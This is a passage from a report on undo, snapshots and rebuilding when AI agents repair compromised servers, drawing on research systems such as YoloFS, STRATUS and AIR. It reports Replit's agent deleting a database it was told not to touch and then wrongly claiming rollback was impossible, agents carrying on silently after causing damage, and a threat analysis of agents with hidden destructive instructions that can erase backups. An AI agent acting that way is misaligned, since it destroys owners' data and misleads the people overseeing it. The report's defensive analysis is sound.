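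A rollback's result also depends on what the snapshot contains. *Returning to Development States* (2026) distinguishes a record of source code changes, a copy of the files on disk, and a full snapshot of the live machine. *DeltaBox* (2026) warns that restoring files without the memory of running processes leaves the two inconsistent. On a compromised server, a miner that is already running would survive a file rollback, while restoring a full snapshot would bring back any miner that was running when the snapshot was taken.

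### Five common commands

| Action | How to undo it | What to save first | What stays changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a firewall rule | Remove the rule | The old rules, and a way in that the new rule can't block | Connections that the rule cut |
| Stopping a service | Start it again | Its settings, and its memory if that may be evidence | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Deleting a file | Copy it back | The file, its owner, permissions and timestamps | Whatever failed while it was missing |
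| Replacing a stolen key | Issue another new key, since the attacker has the old one | A list of every service that uses the key | Services fail until each has the new key |
| Deleting a volume | Restore a copy, if one exists elsewhere | A tested copy outside the volume | Everything written since the copy |

The firewall rule is the easiest to reverse, but it can lock out an agent that works over the network. Administrators often guard against this by scheduling the rule to be removed after five minutes, then cancelling the removal once they confirm they can still connect.

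In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) call an action fully restorable when three conditions hold: the whole earlier state was recorded, whoever took the action can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They rate changes to credentials, access or availability as "hard to recover" and say the agent should ask before making each one. Asking every time is sensible for changes to keys, but strict for restarting a small website's service.

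Experiments show that an undo can fail even when the snapshot is perfect. A simulated agent edited a text file, somebody else edited it afterwards, and the researchers then restored the file from a snapshot. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in different paragraphs, and stopped without changing anything when they were on the same line.

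### When the earlier state is infected too

An owner undoing an ordinary mistake wants to restore the state just before it, but recovering from a break-in requires a state saved before the attacker arrived, and there may not be one.

If the miner in the Codex case dated from August 2024, it had been there for 19 months when the developer complained about the fans. If the developer had kept daily backups for 90 days, the oldest would have been made about 16 months after the infection, so all 90 would contain the malware. Hourly backups wouldn't have helped, because only a longer retention period would have preserved a copy from before the infection.

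Keeping one extra backup a month for two years would have preserved some copies from before the infection. With 24 monthly copies, an investigator could find the first one containing the miner in at most five checks by opening the middle copy on a clean machine and halving the range each time. But this would only show when the miner's file appeared. The attacker may have got in earlier by another route, or renamed the malware at some point.

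Even a clean copy from July 2024 would be a poor choice to restore. It would lack 20 months of customers' orders and security updates, and it might have the same weakness that let the attacker in. It would mainly be useful for comparison, since any scheduled job on the current machine that isn't in the old copy would be worth investigating.

If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the owner can recover it from a snapshot taken just before the agent started. Copying out only that folder is safer than restoring the whole snapshot, which also brings back the miner, the attacker's login keys and the unpatched application. After a full restore, the server should stay off the network until somebody has repeated the repairs.

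Rollback cannot undo losses outside the server. Restoring the server doesn't retrieve the passwords an attacker has copied or the hours a shop was closed, and an attacker who noticed the clean-up will still know about it. Rollback can even create new problems when the restored server no longer matches the systems outside it. If the owner changed a database password after taking the snapshot, the restored server will try the old password and fail to connect. If the monthly billing ran after the snapshot, the restored server may have no record of it and charge everyone again.

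### Saving a copy before each command

The simplest design for undoing an agent's mistakes appears in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025):

1. A program sorts each command as safe, forbidden or uncertain.
2. Before an uncertain command, it saves a snapshot.
3. It runs the command and reads the exit status.
4. If the status reports an error, it restores the snapshot. Otherwise it deletes the snapshot.

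The weakness is in the last step, because a command that deletes the wrong folder reports no error. The program therefore discards the only remaining copy, which the owner now needs.

In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the approver decides after seeing what the command did. The command runs in a container while the system records its file operations and network attempts. If the approver rejects the result, the system starts a fresh container from a snapshot. The container has no network access, because a rollback can't recall anything that has left it.

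*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether the damage was recoverable, it was permanent in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29%, and was easy to repair in 31%. People are more likely to report serious damage than a mistake they fixed quickly, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

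YoloFS is a layer between a coding agent and the disk that holds the agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. Its developers tested Claude Code on 11 routine tasks whose commands secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal changes, but the user could still reject them.

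YoloFS also keeps changes the agent abandons, whereas some ordinary rollback systems discard everything done after the restored snapshot. This helps investigators, who may need to see what went wrong.

YoloFS is less suited to cleaning a live server. If the agent deletes a malicious scheduled job, the deletion changes only the agent's view of the disk, and the real scheduler keeps running the job until the user accepts the change. Malware that was already running works outside the YoloFS layer, so YoloFS doesn't hold back its changes. YoloFS also doesn't undo killing a process. It would be more useful for preparing a repair on a copy of the disk.

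### Undo stacks and health checks

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that repairs faults in cloud services without a person. It has separate agents for detecting a fault, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing failed repairs. Each repair works like a database transaction:

1. The system locks out its other agents that can make changes, and records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. The system puts each change on a stack, with the information needed to reverse it.
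3. The system measures the severity of the fault again.
4. If the service hasn't crashed and the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest, and the repair agent can try something else.

The system refuses commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The severity score is

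severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If every undo works perfectly and nobody else changes the system, the severity can never end up higher than it started.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in one benchmark and 9 of 18 in another. The next best agent solved 6 of the 13. Undoing failed attempts made a large difference. STRATUS solved 3 of the 13 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had only one attempt at each problem.

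Some of the success in the second benchmark was artificial. In eight problems, the system made the simulated fault disappear by restarting the failing parts, which Chen and colleagues admit may not work in reality. Malware with a working persistence mechanism would come back after the restart. Independent evidence from real companies is also scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, notes that every report it found of operations agents in production came from the operator that built the agent.

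The guarantee also fails on a compromised host, because the attacker can make changes that the lock doesn't prevent. A worse problem is that the severity score can cause the undo agent to reverse containment. Suppose all the weights are 1 and a miner has raised one alert, so the score is 1. The agent disconnects the server, which clears the alert but breaks one service guarantee and leaves one machine unhealthy. The score is now 2, so the undo agent reconnects the server and the attacker gets back in. Good containment often makes a service look less healthy, so a system like this needs a separate rule against reversing containment automatically.

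An undo action can also be useful before anything runs. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps in advance so that the approver can inspect them along with the command.

Agents also have trouble when they don't know whether a command worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on business tasks in which a remote system made the requested change but its confirmation never arrived. The models completed 83.5% of the tasks under normal conditions. They recovered from the lost confirmation in only 46.7% of the trials they could normally complete. An agent that simply tried again produced duplicate changes in 53.3% of all trials.

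During an intrusion, an agent could ask for a new login key, lose the connection and ask again. The server's owner would then have two new keys, with nobody keeping track of one of them. In the test, giving each request a unique number prevented duplicates on remote systems that could recognise a repeated number, but many couldn't. Larger models may be better at checking before they retry, though Sah and colleagues report a similar gap between ordinary success and recovery in the commercial models they tested.

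### Agents that repair their own errors

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applies the stages of incident response to an agent's own mistakes. A developer writes rules in advance. Each rule contains the name of the tool that triggers it, a plain-language description of a harmful result, and instructions for responding. One rule covers copying a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. After each use of the named tool, the agent checks whether this has happened. If so, it deletes the copy, looks for others and stops its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

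The researchers report success rates above 90% for detecting errors, repairing them and preventing their return. They tested agents that write code, agents that use a web browser, and agents that act in a simulated home, all running on GPT-5.

The published results add up to 567 tasks in which a code agent caused an incident, but the repair figure covers only 122 of them. AIR repaired all 122. The researchers didn't score the other 445 for repair because they classed those kinds of incident as irreversible. Some, such as badly written code, look repairable, but others involved deleting files or posting them online. For these, AIR could only try to prevent a repetition.

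Repair rates also depended on the written instructions. Without them, the browser agent's rate fell from 97.7% to 76.6%, and the simulated-home agent's from 92.3% to 81.0%. The researchers wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so AIR had been given the risks to look for. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, some of its remedies were impossible, such as "restore deleted file".

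None of this predicts how well an agent would clean a compromised host. AIR checks for damage only after the agent's own actions, not after an attacker's. The agent inspects its surroundings with tools it has reason to trust, but on a compromised host a rootkit can falsify their output. Nothing in the tests undid the agent's repairs, as Actor B's script did in the Codex case. AIR is more relevant to the agent's own mistakes during a clean-up, but the owner would need to have already written a suitable rule.

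Vanlightly doubts that agents should repair their own damage, and describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. An agent's claims about whether something can be undone therefore need checking, including claims that it can't.

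Vanlightly's proposals come from databases and file systems. A system can log every operation before carrying it out, keep unalterable old versions of data, record corrections as new entries instead of overwriting the old ones, and maintain read-only backups. He wants the records to be good enough for a person to carry out the recovery without the agent.

### "It can be undone, so the agent may act alone"

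This argument is attractive because it would spare the owner many approval prompts. Written out, it needs several premises:

1. Somebody has saved everything that the action may change.
2. Somebody will still be able to restore it afterwards.
3. Somebody will notice a mistake while the copy still exists.
4. Restoring the copy won't destroy later work.
5. The action has no effects beyond what the copy contains.
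6. Any harm done before the restoration is acceptable.

A harness can partly enforce the requirement for a saved copy by refusing to act until the snapshot has finished. Waghmare and Sufi's system similarly treats an action as having no saved copy if it can't confirm one. Knowing what an action may change is harder. Waghmare and Sufi had drafted ratings of how hard it is to undo what hundreds of ag
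 tools do, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, his ratings matched the draft for only 75. Most of his changes were towards "harder to undo". If the people who designed the categories can't easily agree with their own draft, an agent in an emergency probably won't classify its commands reliably either.

An agent's action can remove the owner's ability to restore a saved copy. An agent that deletes a login key may have deleted the owner's only way into the system, and at PocketOS, deleting the volume also deleted its backups.

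The weakest point of rollback is probably noticing the mistake. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 68% of the agents whose reaction was known carried on as if nothing had happened. Among the reports that covered when users noticed the harm, most said they noticed at once, but 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware. If an agent deletes a monthly invoicing job and the owner keeps snapshots for only a week, every snapshot containing the job may be gone before anybody notices it is missing.

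Restoring a saved copy of a system also erases work done since the copy was made. This matters most on a busy server, where a rollback may erase an hour of orders. A rollback cannot undo effects outside the copied system, which are common in an intrusion because the agent sends requests to other companies' systems and an attacker may react to what it does. It also cannot undo harm that occurred before the rollback. If a mistaken firewall rule blocks sales all Saturday, the owner can remove the rule in a second but cannot recover the lost sales.

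Rollback does make some actions safe enough for an agent to take without asking. Moving one suspicious file to quarantine, after recording its details, usually meets every condition. Disconnecting a small server through the hosting provider comes close, and it suits pre-authorisation because the owner can judge beforehand how much harm an hour offline would do. For most other changes, an undo reduces the harm from a mistake but doesn't make it safe for the agent to stop asking. Waghmare and Sufi likewise consider an undo command an insufficient reason for autonomy.

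### Rebuilding instead of cleaning

Rebuilding avoids the need for an uninfected backup of the whole machine. For a single web server, it could go like this:

1. Freeze the old server, and keep its disk as evidence.
2. Create a new server from the provider's standard image, with no public access.
3. Install the application from source code that somebody has checked, using versions without the known flaw.
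4. Import only the data, such as customer records and uploaded pictures.
5. Create new keys and passwords, and revoke the old ones.
6. Test the site, then direct visitors to the new server.

An agent can do much of the work of rebuilding a server well. From a clean machine, it can list the packages on a copy of the old disk, write an installation script and compare settings. Mistakes are also easier to undo than on the live system, because the owner can delete the half-built server and run the script again.

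Data imported to the new machine needs care because it may reintroduce the compromise. A full database copy could carry over a hidden trigger like the one in SecRespond. A folder of uploaded pictures can contain a malicious program. Copying the agent's old settings and memory may also restore a malicious hook.

Whether rebuilding is worth the extra work depends on how likely a relapse is. Suppose rebuilding takes six hours longer than cleaning, and a relapse would take 20 hours to fix. Rebuilding then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a relapse by more than 30 percentage points. In the earlier example of a host with eight persistence mechanisms, the search had a 57% chance of missing at least one. If any miss leads to a relapse, rebuilding is the better choice if its own chance of a relapse is below 27%. An owner who puts the same vulnerable application on the new server won't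 get the chance that low, as the reinfection in the Codex case shows.

The main difficulty in rebuilding a server is often that nobody remembers how it was set up. A machine adjusted by hand for five years may take days to reproduce, and some equipment can't stop for that long. Cleaning such equipment may be the only practical choice, at least for a while, with outside monitoring in case something survived. Cleaning is also reasonable when the malware ran only under a restricted account and good outside records show what it did. For an ordinary rented server, rebuilding is usually better, and keeping the installation script makes the next rebuild easier.

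### Backups beyond the agent's reach

Every recovery method depends on copies that survive both the attacker and the agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose agents carry a hidden destructive instruction. If the agents' credentials can also change the backups, rollback may fail entirely or restore the hidden instruction. Matsuoka found no public record of the full scenario, but a single agent with a powerful token is enough to lose the backups.

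The agent's credentials should not allow it to delete or overwrite any backup, shorten how long backups are kept, or close the account that holds them. The same goes for every credential stored on the server, since an agent or an attacker may find it. A separate backup account can fetch copies from the server, so that the server holds no password for the backups. A snapshot under the same hosting account is convenient for quick repairs, but it is not a protected copy if the agent's token can delete it. A project's Git history isn't protected either because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, it is stored in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

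Rollback also depends on how the system discards old backups. If it keeps only the latest 90 copies, an attacker who can trigger backups could make 90 new ones in an afternoon and push out every clean copy. Keeping each copy for a fixed time prevents this, though the owner also needs a limit on storage costs and an alert when the number of copies jumps.

The owner can test the arrangement before an emergency by making a disposable backup and trying to delete it with the agent's credentials. The attempt should fail. The owner can also restore another backup to an isolated machine to find out whether the backup works and how long recovery takes.
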